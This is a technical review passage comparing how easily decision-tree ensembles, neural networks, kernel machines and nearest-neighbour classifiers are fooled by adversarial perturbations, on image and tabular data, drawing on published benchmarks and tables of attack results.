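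Kantchelian and colleagues explain the brittleness by this concentration of weight, since a small change to a heavily weighted pixel has a large effect on the score. For example, suppose two linear models both give an image a score of 2. One has 100 weights of 0.1, and the other has four weights of 2.5 and ignores all other pixels. If every pixel can move by up to 1 in the attacker's direction, these are the smallest changes that bring the score to zero:

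| Distance | 100 weights of 0.1 | Four weights of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 20 pixels | 1 pixel |
| L1 | 20 | 0.8 |
| L2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| L-infinity | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Concentrating the weights on a few features makes a large difference in L0, L1 and L2 distance but none in L-infinity, where only the sum of the absolute weights matters. That sum is 10 for both models. An L1 penalty limits this sum, so a sparse model is more vulnerable in L-infinity distance only if its absolute weights have a larger sum relative to its scores. The explanation therefore works well for L0, L1 and L2 but is incomplete for L-infinity.

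### How the design affects the ranking

The unequal attacks favour the neural network and the RBF-SVM. But the convex polytope machine, a shallow network, faced an exact attack, as the trees did, and was still more robust than both tree ensembles, so unequal attacks can't explain that gap. The RBF-SVM's first place is less certain, because a stronger attack might have moved it below the convex polytope machine.

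MNIST's nearly binary pixels probably put the trees at a disadvantage, because most pixel values lie close to the trees' thresholds. Rounding every pixel to black or white before classification would remove much of this weakness. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) found that even a leading defence for neural networks did little better than such rounding. L-infinity results on MNIST therefore depend heavily on how a model treats nearly black and nearly white pixels, which matters much less in ordinary photographs.

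Andriushchenko and Hein's results also suggest that trees can do better on other images. They trained standard boosted trees to distinguish pairs of road signs in colour photographs and allowed L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. For a 100 km/h limit and a roadworks sign, the error rose only from 0.9% to 6.0%. For 30 and 70 km/h limits, it rose from 14.2% to 31.4%. Perturbations of this size fool undefended networks on CIFAR-10 almost every time, as in Nakkiran's experiment. But telling two signs apart is much easier than sorting photographs into ten classes, so a standard network might have resisted the changes just as well on the signs.

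The choice of settings has a less predictable effect. Kantchelian and colleagues tuned every model directly on the test set because they wanted the best version of each family, not a fair estimate of its accuracy. The error rates are therefore all slightly too low. More importantly, a difference of one or two images could decide which version represented a family. Models with nearly equal accuracy can differ widely in robustness, as Tanay and Griffin found when they varied the regularisation of a linear SVM, so a different forest or network with four errors might have ranked differently for robustness.

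The neural network was also small, with 150 hidden units and no convolutional layers, so its result is weak evidence about the networks people use for images. The task was easy too, because 2s and 6s look different enough to leave a lot of space between the classes. A model that puts its boundary in the middle of that space will be robust. Tree training ignores distance and may put the boundary close to one class, so an easy task could exaggerate the trees' disadvantage. On a harder task with classes closer together, every model has less room for its boundary, and the differences between model families might shrink.

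### The same attack on trees and a convolutional network

A label-only attack avoids part of the imbalance because it works in the same way on any classifier. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) describes one that searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest. For an image $x_0$ with the correct label $y_0$ and a direction $\theta$, the distance to the boundary is

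$$g(\theta) = \min_{\lambda > 0} \lambda \quad \text{subject to} \quad c\!\left(x_0 + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\lVert \theta \rVert}\right) \neq y_0 .$$

The attacker measures this distance by moving along the direction until the label changes, then narrowing down where it changes. They repeat this for slightly different directions and turn towards those where the boundary is nearer. Although a tree's output changes in jumps, a small turn usually changes the distance to the boundary only slightly, so the attacker can still tell which way to turn.

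The study tested the attack on a convolutional network and on LightGBM boosted trees. Both classified all ten MNIST digits, the network with 99.5% accuracy and the trees with 98.1%. The average L2 perturbation was 1.01 for the network and 0.55 for the trees. A gradient-based attack with full access to the network averaged 0.99, so the label-only attack was nearly as effective against it. The label-only attack also used more queries on the network, about 126,000 per image compared with 32,000 for the trees, which should have narrowed the gap.

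*BOSH* (2019) repeated the comparison with the same model designs and a better search. Instead of following one direction to the end, the attacker starts with a pool of random directions, regularly drops the worst half, and replaces them with new ones similar to the best found so far. The average L2 perturbations in the two studies were:

| Search | Convolutional network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
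| Single direction, 2018 study | 1.01 | 0.55 |
| Single direction, 2019 study | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| Pool of directions, 2019 study | 0.91 | 0.72 |

The trees needed smaller changes in every row, but the gap varies from 13% to 46%, so its direction is more reliable than its size. The two results for trees under the single-direction search are especially hard to reconcile because they come from the same attack and training recipe. Samples of about 100 images might explain some of the difference.

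The same attack can also measure distance less accurately on one model than on another. *BOSH* reports the L2 distances that attacks reached from about 400 random starts on one MNIST image. On the network, a gradient-based attack always finished between 1.41 and 1.47, and a label-only attack between 1.36 and 1.55. On boosted trees, the label-only attack finished anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, so a single run can overestimate the distance threefold. The improved search accordingly reduced the average distance more on the trees (24%) than on the network (about 15%).

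This bias makes trees look more robust than they are, so the real gap is probably larger than the table shows. The exact results from Chen and colleagues also suggest that trees are more fragile. Their boosted trees for telling 2s from 6s had an average L2 distance of 0.182, about a fifth of the 0.91 for the ten-digit network. The two-digit task should have favored the trees, because it leaves an attacker only one wrong answer to aim for, while an attacker facing ten digits can choose the closest of nine. The network's true average is unknown, but increasing the pool from 30 directions to 100 only lowered the estimate from 0.91 to 0.87. The estimate would have to be about five times too high to close the gap.

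The trees in the label-only comparisons made almost four times as many errors on clean images as the network. This may partly explain why they were easier to fool, since a less accurate model may have more images near its decision boundary. But lower accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the trees in the 2016 benchmark were as accurate as the network and still did worse under attack.

The networks are still not robust. An L2 change of 0.91 spread evenly over an MNIST image would change each pixel by only about eight brightness levels. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* describes networks as still highly susceptible to tiny changes even on this simple dataset.

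### How fragile are standard trees in absolute terms?

Chen and colleagues measured standard XGBoost models on larger image tasks, but they included no distances for neural networks. Their statement that trees are vulnerable in a similar way to deep networks therefore doesn't say which family is worse. The average L-infinity perturbations were:

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Best-effort attack | Exact attack |
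|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits | 200 boosted trees | 98.0% | 0.072 | not run |
| Fashion-MNIST | 200 boosted trees | 90.3% | 0.049 | not run |
| 2s and 6s | 1,000 boosted trees | 99.8% | 0.168 | 0.064 |
| 2s and 6s | random forest of 1,000 trees | 98.3% | 0.180 | 0.121 |

Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The perturbations to these pictures and to the ten digits looked like imperceptible noise.

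In the last two rows, the best-effort attack puts boosted trees and the forest almost level, but the exact attack shows that the forest withstood changes nearly twice as large. The figures for ten digits and Fashion-MNIST are probably too high because they also come from a best-effort attack. An exact attack in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* gave an average of only 0.014 for similar boosted trees on the ten digits.

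Carlini, Katz and colleagues calculated an exact average of 0.038 for a small MNIST network. This is higher, but it doesn't mean the network was more robust than the trees, because the attacker in their test had to produce a particular wrong digit, which usually takes a larger change than producing any wrong digit.

Trees aren't unusually fragile on images compared with other data, either. Chen and colleagues ran the same best-effort attack on eight non-image datasets, and the average perturbation that fooled standard boosted trees ranged from 0.014 to 0.215. Only one dataset's average was above the 0.072 for MNIST.

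*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) tested the smallest change that an 8-bit image allows, letting pixels vary by one brightness level inside a window that moved across the digit one pixel at a time. These changes made an ensemble of 25 trees of depth 10 misclassify many MNIST images. Larger ensembles were only slightly more accurate but much more robust, so results for very small ensembles may exaggerate how fragile tree ensembles are. This objection doesn't apply to the 2016 benchmark, whose boosted model had 1,000 trees.

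### When trees don't split on raw pixels

Trees look less fragile in a study that compressed the images first. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, used principal component analysis, which replaces the pixels with weighted sums that capture as much of the variation between images as possible. They kept 25 of these sums, scaled them to run from 0 to 1, and trained trees up to five levels deep. They then measured the average L-infinity change that fooled each model on 100 images it had classified correctly:

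| Task | Nearest neighbour (exact) | Single tree (exact) | Random forest (best-effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.070 | 0.123 | 0.250 |
| Dresses and sandals | 0.075 | 0.115 | 0.188 |
| T-shirts and shirts | 0.029 | 0.079 | 0.188 |

The single tree was more robust than the nearest-neighbour classifier on all three tasks when both were tested with exact attacks. The forest was tested with two best-effort attacks, and its figures are the lower of the two results, so its true distances may be smaller.

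These distances aren't comparable to those for raw pixels, because changing one compressed feature changes many pixels at once. But the result is consistent with the idea that nearly binary pixels partly explain why trees are fragile. A weighted sum of many pixels usually takes a wide range of values, so far fewer images need to lie close to a threshold. Yang and colleagues did not test neural networks, so we can't tell from their results whether compression would also reverse the ranking between trees and networks.

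### How far has the result been reproduced?

The 2016 benchmark and the two label-only studies directly support the claim that tree ensembles are more susceptible than neural networks. The label-only studies are not fully independent, because they used the same boosted-tree recipe and network design. None of the three studies compared standard trees with standard networks on Fashion-MNIST or on photographs. Researchers have little reason to run the comparison on photographs, because trees are a poor choice for classifying them.

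*Transferability in Machine Learning* provides indirect evidence, because it tested models on adversarial examples built against other kinds of model. Deep networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers resisted these fairly well, while single decision trees, logistic regression and SVMs were considerably more vulnerable. But a model that resists such examples can still be easy to fool with examples built against it. The two kinds of test can also rank the same family very differently: SVMs did poorly here, but the RBF-SVM came first in the 2016 benchmark.

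On images, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found kernel machines consistently more robust than neural networks with standard training. This fits the RBF-SVM's lead over the neural network in the 2016 ranking, but the paper did not include tree ensembles.

Other 2026 studies compare trees with networks on tabular data, and their results disagree. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a random forest's accuracy collapsed to about 27%, while two neural networks lost accuracy more gradually as the budget grew. In Zaro's study, the trees did far better than the networks. The features in these studies are not pixels, so neither result confirms or refutes the ranking on images.

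## Do kernel machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers resist better?

On small greyscale images, kernel machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers usually withstand larger perturbations than neural networks with standard training. The evidence is more mixed for colour photographs and tabular data, where these classifiers are often less accurate even on unperturbed inputs.

### Why locality might help

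Both kinds of model judge an input by its distance to stored training examples. The Gaussian kernel can be written as

$$K(x, x_i) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity fades. It is 0.61 at a distance of one width and 0.01 at three. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves along the weights, but the score of a Gaussian kernel machine, $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i)$, fades to zero far from the data.

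The slope of this score also has a limit. Write $\lVert f \rVert_K^2 = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j K(x_i, x_j)$ for the overall size of the model. Then for any two inputs $x$ and $z$,

$$|f(x) - f(z)| \le \frac{\lVert f \rVert_K}{\sigma}\, \lVert x - z \rVert_2 , \qquad \text{so} \qquad r_2(x) \ge \frac{\sigma\, |f(x)|}{\lVert f \rVert_K} .$$

Regularisation adds a multiple of $\lVert f \rVert_K^2$ to the training loss, which lowers the limit on the slope. A wider kernel would also lower the limit if $\lVert f \rVert_K$ stayed the same, but $\lVert f \rVert_K$ often grows, so widening the kernel doesn't reliably make the model safer. For example, suppose two training examples from opposite classes are 1 apart, and the model must give them scores of 1 and −1. With a width of 0.5, weights of 1.16 and −1.16 are enough. With a width of 10, the examples have a similarity of 0.995, so the weights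 must be about 200 and −200.

Locality also protects against changes in directions in which the data don't vary. Suppose all the data lie in a flat subspace, and an attacker moves an input a distance $h$ at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the squared distance to every training example grows by the same $h^2$, so the nearest neighbour stays the same. The move multiplies the score of a Gaussian kernel machine without a constant term by $\exp(-h^2/2\sigma^2)$, which can't change the score's sign. Neural networks can be very sensitive to changes in these directions, as Melamed and colleagues proved for two-layer networks. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) credits Khoury and Hadfield-Menell with a similar argument for nearest neighbours.

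Many small changes still add up. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.1 moves the image an L2 distance of 2.8, which may be enough to bring it closer to another class than to its own.

### Low confidence in wrong answers

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow RBF network, which is confident in a class only near a learned centre. Under the fast gradient sign method with an epsilon of 0.25, it misclassified 55.4% of MNIST images, compared with 89.4% for the maxout network. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean images. Given random noise, it never assigned any digit a probability above 0.5.

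They call such networks "naturally immune" in the sense that they have low confidence when fooled. By the usual measure, robust test error, a network that gets more than half its inputs wrong is not robust. Low confidence is useful if the system can decline to answer, for instance by passing an unclear cheque to a clerk. An attacker can then stop the system from reading a cheque but can't easily make it accept the wrong amount.

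Even that protection depends on the attack, because the fast gradient sign method isn't designed to find confident mistakes. Someone attacking a system that can decline to classify an image would move the image towards another digit's centre, where confidence is higher. The 55.4% is also only a lower limit on the robust test error, and a one-step attack may miss many errors on such a strongly curved model.

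Goodfellow and colleagues hoped to combine this caution with the accuracy of deep networks, but every deep model with enough of it to resist attack had a high error on its training data. One likely reason is that an RBF unit has almost no output or gradient when its centre is far from the input, so the gradient gives little information about which way to move the centre. Kernel machines avoid this difficulty by using the training examples as centres and learning only the weights, which is a convex problem with the usual losses.

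### The 2026 comparison

Yadav and colleagues published the broadest comparison of kernel machines and neural networks in November 2026. They used five image datasets: Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), QMNIST (a reconstruction of MNIST), SVHN (house numbers in street photographs) and CIFAR-10. They tested the Gaussian kernel and the Laplacian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x - x_i \rVert / \sigma)$, which has a sharp peak at each training example. They trained the kernel machines with square loss, logistic loss or the hinge loss used in SVMs.

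The networks were fully connected networks, the small convolutional network LeNet-5, and a much larger WideResNet. For each type of model, Yadav and colleagues chose the settings with the best clean accuracy on validation data. They then attacked the chosen model with 100 steps of PGD and with APGD, and kept the lower of the two accuracies.

They report that kernel machines kept up to 40 percentage points more accuracy than networks with ten classes, and up to 70 points more with two. The 70-point gap comes from telling T-shirts from bags at an L-infinity budget of 20/255, where a Gaussian kernel machine with logistic loss beat a fully connected network. The ten-class results under PGD, in percent, include these:

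| Model | Fashion-MNIST: clean | 8/255 | 20/255 | KMNIST: clean | 8/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |
| Laplacian, square loss | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| Laplacian, logistic loss | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
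| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the kernel machines are far more robust than either network, and most come within a percentage point of LeNet's clean accuracy. On KMNIST, both networks do better than all four kernel machines at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and LeNet beats the Gaussian SVM even at 20/255. The claim that kernel machines are "consistently more robust" is too strong, because the ranking on KMNIST depends on the budget.

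Some of the figures also need caution. For the Gaussian SVM on KMNIST at 40/255, the paper's text gives an accuracy of 16.2%, but its table gives 3.9%.

### Distance image by image

Yadav and colleagues also compared the models on 388 Fashion-MNIST images that every model classified correctly. For each image and model, they repeatedly narrowed the budget to find the smallest L-infinity perturbation with which their attack succeeded.

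The kernel machine with a square loss was harder to fool than the fully connected network on most of these images. On the median image, the kernel machine with a logistic loss withstood larger changes than even adversarially trained networks. Kernel machines also did better in similar tests on 423 KMNIST images and 479 QMNIST images. Differences in clean accuracy can't explain these results, but a weak attack could, because the distances come from a best-effort attack that may have missed smaller changes that would fool the models.

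### Could the gradients be misleading?

Yadav and colleagues checked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that uses only the model's scores. It adds a random pattern of equal-sized increases and decreases to the image, subtracts the same pattern from the original image, and estimates the slope from the difference in loss. SPSA might do better than PGD if PGD were failing because of useless gradients, but it did worse on every full kernel machine they tested.

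SPSA did expose masking in models that approximate the Laplacian kernel with a fixed number of random features to reduce computation. On KMNIST at 8/255, one such model was 84.6% accurate under PGD but only 30.1% accurate under SPSA. SPSA can therefore detect masking, at least in severe cases.

The SPSA test is less convincing as proof that the other models have no gradient masking. On KMNIST, with perturbations of up to 40/255, SPSA left the full Laplacian machine with a square loss at 61.4% accuracy, while PGD left it at 13.5%. An attack that misses so many adversarial examples could also miss the ones that PGD misses. The Laplacian machine with logistic loss also gave a suspicious result on Fashion-MNIST. Its accuracy fell only from 33.8% to 26.0% when the perturbation limit rose from 32/255 to 55/255, while the Laplacian SVM's fell from 12.7% to 0.3%. The first model may be robust on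 about a quarter of the images, or the attack may be getting stuck on them.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks, which were designed for neural networks, may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. They consider this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces. That argument is weaker for the Laplacian kernel, which has sharp peaks.

### Colour photographs

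The evidence that kernel machines resist better is much weaker on colour images. On SVHN, a Gaussian kernel machine with a very narrow width correctly classified only 62.6% of clean images and 34.4% of images attacked with a budget of 8/255. Yadav and colleagues then turned it into a recursive feature machine, which repeatedly rescales the input to emphasise the directions that most affect its score. Clean accuracy rose to 82.5%, but accuracy at 8/255 fell to 21.3%. The recursive feature machine was more accurate than the original at budgets up to 2/255 and less accurate from 4/255 on.

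They still rank a Gaussian recursive feature machine as the most robust model they tried on SVHN, ahead of both networks. The Laplacian kernel machine only matched the fully connected network.

The paper tested five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as cars and cats, rather than all ten classes together. Kernel machines beat the fully connected network on four of the five pairs, by up to 4 percentage points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines in L2 distance and more robust in L-infinity. The paper reports these results as gaps between models without giving the accuracies, so a reader can't judge whether the kernel machines were useful classifiers. The results don't show that a kernel machine can replace a network on ten-class photographs and also be harder to fool.

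### Why earlier studies found kernel SVMs fragile

The RBF-SVM came first in the 2016 benchmark, but other studies were less favourable. According to Yadav and colleagues, T. T. Wang found in a 2021 thesis that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust. Han and Rubinstein (2017) attacked Gaussian SVMs with gradient descent and found that carefully reducing the kernel's smoothness made the SVMs substantially harder to fool.

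Smoothness here means how gradually the model's score can bend. To fit two nearby examples of opposite classes, a very smooth kernel needs large weights that almost cancel, like the 200 and −200 in the example. Those weights could make the score steep elsewhere. A less smooth or narrower kernel can fit each example locally with smaller weights.

Yadav and colleagues' experiments partly support this explanation. They used a family of kernels that runs from the Laplacian to the Gaussian, with fixed width and regularisation within each dataset. On SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, robust accuracy fell as the kernel became smoother, but there was no clear pattern on Fashion-MNIST. Narrower Laplacian kernels were generally more robust at larger budgets, though often less accurate on clean data. The effect of width varied more between datasets for Gaussian kernels.

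Only strong regularisation had much effect. It improved robustness to larger perturbations on the three greyscale datasets, again with a loss of clean accuracy, but gave no consistent benefit on SVHN.

The training loss can reverse which kernel is more robust, so smoothness can't be the whole explanation. With a logistic loss on KMNIST and perturbations of 40/255, the Gaussian machine kept an accuracy of 73.4% and the Laplacian one 12.5%. A finding that "kernel SVMs" are or aren't robust is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the kernel, its width and the loss.

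### Adversarial training for kernel machines

Standard adversarial training is awkward for kernel machines. Fitting a model to worst-case inputs that keep moving breaks the guarantee that the best solution is a weighted sum of similarities to the original examples. Yadav and colleagues instead assume that the score is nearly linear within the budget, so that an L-infinity attack can change it by about $\epsilon \lVert \nabla f(x_i) \rVert_1$. For two classes with labels $y_i$ of 1 or −1, they minimise

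$$\sum_i \Big[ \log\big(1 + e^{-y_i f(x_i)}\big) + \epsilon\, \lVert \nabla f(x_i) \rVert_1 \Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert f \rVert_K^2 .$$

The middle term penalises a steep score at each training example. This problem is convex, and its solution adds terms with the kernel's derivatives to the usual weighted sum. The kernel must be twice differentiable, which rules out the Laplacian kernel. The version for more than two classes restricts the form of the solution to save memory and is no longer convex.

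For a linear model, the penalty reduces to L1 weight decay, and like weight decay it still applies where the model is right by a wide margin. This may partly explain the loss of accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the resulting model had the lowest clean accuracy of the 13 compared.

The gain in robustness was large. On KMNIST, the model correctly classified 88.4% of clean images and 82.4% of images with adversarial perturbations of size 20/255. LeNet with standard training classified 57.6% correctly at the same perturbation size. Training the model took about 24 hours, compared with about 30 seconds for the standard version.

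### Tabular data and the Adult exception

Yadav and colleagues also tested three tabular datasets with an attack called CaFA, which keeps each altered row valid. It respects the type of each feature, learns rules linking the columns from the data, and repairs any row that breaks them. These are the accuracies, in percent, without an attack and after the repaired attack at a budget of 0.03:

| Dataset | Fully connected network | Kernel machine, square loss | Recursive feature machine |
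|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 94.8 → 38.1 | 92.6 → 36.8 | 95.2 → 56.4 |
| Bank marketing | 87.8 → 80.8 | 89.7 → 85.6 | 89.7 → 66.2 |
| Adult (predicting income) | 84.3 → 61.3 | 72.4 → 45.4 | 80.8 → 33.7 |

They conclude that kernel machines are more robust on the phishing and bank data. But on each dataset only one of the two kernel machines beats the network at this budget, and it's a different one each time. Someone who picked a kernel machine in advance could have ended up with a less robust model than the network.

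On Adult, the network was clearly more robust than both kernel machines at every budget tested. Yadav and colleagues don't know why. The plain kernel machine was a poor model there even without an attack. It was less accurate than always guessing the lower income group, which includes about three quarters of the people in the original dataset. That doesn't explain the result for the recursive feature machine, which was only 3.5 points less accurate than the network before the attack but ended almost 28 points below it. The accuracies under attack cover only rows that satisfied the rules, so the models may have been scored on different rows.

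### How many neighbours, and how far apart are the classes?

A nearest-neighbour classifier's robustness depends on the number of neighbours that vote, $k$, and on whether the classes overlap. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) proves that if both labels occur around an input and $k$ stays fixed, the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction shrinks to zero as the training set grows.

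Suppose a classifier uses the three nearest neighbours ($k = 3$) in a region where 90% of examples have label 1 and 10% have label 0. The probability that three neighbouring examples all have label 0 is only 0.001. But if a small neighbourhood contains 10,000 separate groups of three, about ten of those groups will have only label 0, and an attacker just has to move the input next to one. With more data, the nearest such group is likely to be closer. These groups reduce accuracy only slightly, because a random input rarely lands beside one.

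If $k$ grows quickly enough with the training set, the votes average out everywhere and the classifier becomes as robust as the most accurate possible rule. The proof requires $k$ on the order of $\sqrt{dn \log n}$, for $n$ training examples with $d$ features. For MNIST that is about 23,000 of the 60,000 training images, ignoring the constant factor. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri call such values too high to use in practice, and leave open whether a smaller $k$ would be enough.

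Where the classes don't overlap, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier can be robust. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) also concludes that it is robust when every point's label is certain. This is because an attacker has to move an input at least $(b-a)/2$ to change the prediction, where $a$ is the input's distance from the nearest example of its own class and $b$ is its distance from the nearest example of any other class.

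This suggests deleting training examples until the classes are well separated. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri did this but kept every example whose label and surroundings looked reliable. The pruned classifier beat the standard one on abalone shells and an artificial two-dimensional task. On handwritten 1s and 7s, with only 2,000 training images, it was slightly worse under small perturbations and better under large ones. Yang and colleagues remove the fewest examples needed to keep those with different labels at least $2r$ apart, where $r$ is the desired robustness. They report that this consistently made nearest-neighbour classifiers, trees and forests more robust.

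### What exact attacks on nearest neighbours found

Early attacks on nearest-neighbour classifiers made them look more robust than they are. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) moved an input in a straight line towards each training example of another class until the label changed, and described the shortest such move as optimal for $k = 1$. Wang, Liu and colleagues showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) that it isn't, because the shortest path to the region where another example is the nearest neighbour doesn't always point towards that example.

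Their exact attack picks a training example $x_j$ with a different label and finds the smallest $\delta$ for which

$$\lVert x + \delta - x_j \rVert^2 \le \lVert x + \delta - x_i \rVert^2$$

for every example $x_i$ of the correct class. The squared terms in $\delta$ cancel, so the constraints are linear and the problem is easy to solve. The attack repeats this for every possible $x_j$ and keeps the smallest result. For an MNIST image there are about 54,000 such problems, but a quick lower bound on each distance rules out all but two or three. Unlike for tree ensembles, the exact answer takes only polynomial time. The average L2 distances on 100 images were:

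| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.49 | 1.13 |
| Gradient attack on a smoothed copy of the classifier | 1.62 | 1.26 |
| Straight line to a nearby example | 1.85 | 1.45 |
| Straight line to a class average | 4.56 | 4.18 |

The exact method becomes impractical when more neighbours vote. For telling 0s from 8s, Wang, Liu and colleagues could place the average minimal perturbation between 2.27 and 2.49 with one neighbour, but only between 2.18 and 3.79 with nine. These ranges overlap, so they don't show whether extra neighbours help. On defences that combine nearest neighbours with neural networks, *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) later found much smaller perturbations than earlier attacks had.

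Adversarial examples for nearest neighbours can also look different from those for neural networks. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), perturbing MNIST images by up to 0.5 per pixel reduced a hardened network's accuracy to zero, but nearest neighbours still classified 78% of the same images correctly. An attack designed for nearest neighbours fooled them more often, but its images began to resemble the digit the attacker was aiming for, so classifying them as that digit was no longer clearly a mistake.

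Wang, Liu and colleagues also compared the one-nearest-neighbour classifier with a convolutional network, at an L-infinity budget of 0.1:

| Dataset | Model | Clean test error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 1.1% | 81.7% |
| MNIST | Nearest neighbour | 3.4% | 27.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional network | 9.4% | 81.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Nearest neighbour | 23.5% | 78.3% |

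The network faced only a best-effort attack, so its true error under attack may be higher. On MNIST, the nearest-neighbour classifier is clearly harder to fool than the network. On Fashion-MNIST, its lead under attack is less than four points, and it makes two and a half times as many errors as the network on clean images. Wang, Liu and colleagues don't recommend it for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, where its error on clean images is too high for a useful comparison.

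## Which families break most easily on tabular data?

No model family is the easiest to fool on every tabular dataset. When researchers run the same attack on trees and networks, which is easier to fool changes from one dataset to the next, and two networks trained on the same data can differ more in robustness than a network and a tree ensemble do. The results also depend on which changes the attacker may make, because an attacker has much less freedom to edit a table row than an image.

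### Why image results may not carry over

A loan application mixes sums of money, whole numbers, yes-or-no answers and categories such as the purpose of the loan, whereas the pixels of a digit image all have the same units and can take any brightness between black and white. An attacker can change one pixel without changing its neighbours, but some columns in a loan application depend on each other, so changing one requires changing another. The applicant can't change some columns because the lender fills them in or gets them from a credit bureau.

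Many tables also have far fewer columns than an image has pixels, so tiny changes have less room to add up. But a model with few features can still be fragile, as the tree ensembles with eight features showed. And some tables have more columns than some images have pixels, such as a malware dataset with 24,222 columns.

Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, add the rules of the table to the evasion problem. They write each rule as a function $g_j$ of the row that must not exceed a limit $b_j$. The attacker then has to solve

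$$\text{minimise } \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x+\delta) \le b, \quad c(x+\delta) \neq c(x).$$

An equation between columns counts as two such rules, one in each direction. An attack that ignores the rules may fool the model with a row that no real applicant could have, or that a simple consistency check would reject. Some industrial control systems run such a check alongside the classifier by comparing sensor readings with known physical relationships.

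### A loan application

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, worked out the rules for a large set of real loans from Lending Club, a US lender. Each loan has 47 inputs. They treated 19 of these as fixed, because the lender controls them, and kept every input between the lowest and highest values in the training data. They also found ten relationships between inputs. One is the formula for the monthly instalment $I$ on a loan of $L$ at a monthly interest rate $R$ over $T$ months:

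$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1} .$$

A loan of \$10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of \$332. If a lower instalment improves the applicant's score, an attack designed for images might reduce it to \$300 without changing the other columns, but a loan with those terms can't exist. If the lender fixes the rate at 1% and offers only 36 or 60 months, the instalment must be either 3.32% or 2.22% of the loan. The valid combinations of amount, rate, term and instalment then form two lines, and an attacker has to stay on one or jump to the other. An applicant who wants an instalment of \$300 over 36 months must borrow about \$9,030.

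A single epsilon for all columns means little on tabular data. Suppose we rescale every column to run from 0 to 1 and allow an L-infinity change of 0.05. If loans range from \$1,000 to \$40,000 and incomes from zero to \$1 million, an applicant may change the loan by up to \$1,950 and overstate income by up to \$50,000. The loan term can't change, because its only two values, 36 and 60 months, become 0 and 1. A count of past defaults that runs from 0 to 10 can't change either, because 0.05 is half a default.

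Measuring changes in standard deviations has the same drawback. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) attacked a small credit-scoring network by changing each column by up to 0.05 standard deviations. If 10% of applicants answer yes to a yes-or-no question coded as 1 or 0, that column has a standard deviation of 0.3. The attack could then change an answer by at most 0.015, which would not produce a valid answer. The network was still vulnerable through its other columns. A one-step attack lowered its AUC, the chance that it rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, from 0.735 to 0.658. Baviskar did not test any tree models.

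Distance also doesn't measure how difficult or risky a change is for the attacker. A loan applicant can ask for a smaller loan for free, but paying off an old debt takes money, and claiming a job they don't have is fraud.

### *Boundary on the Table*

In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) attacked an unusually wide range of models on five datasets. The models included logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, two versions of boosted trees (XGBoost and CatBoost), the language model RoBERTa, and TabPFN, a network pretrained for tables.

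Their attack needs only the predicted label. It ranks the columns with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each one contributed to a prediction, and changes the influential columns until the label changes. It then narrows the gap between the last row that kept its label and the first that lost it, and moves columns back towards their original values where it can. These are the results on two of the datasets, in percent:

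| Model | Credit approval: clean accuracy | Attack success | Forest cover: clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 80.3 | 95.8 | 82.5 | 96.4 |
| CatBoost | 82.1 | 96.1 | 83.6 | 97.1 |
| Random forest | 80.9 | 95.9 | 81.8 | 96.9 |
| Decision tree | 76.9 | 95.7 | 77.6 | 97.6 |
| Logistic regression | 74.8 | 97.4 | 76.2 | 95.7 |
| TabPFN | 78.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 95.4 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 76.9 | 97.6 | 78.7 | 95.5 |

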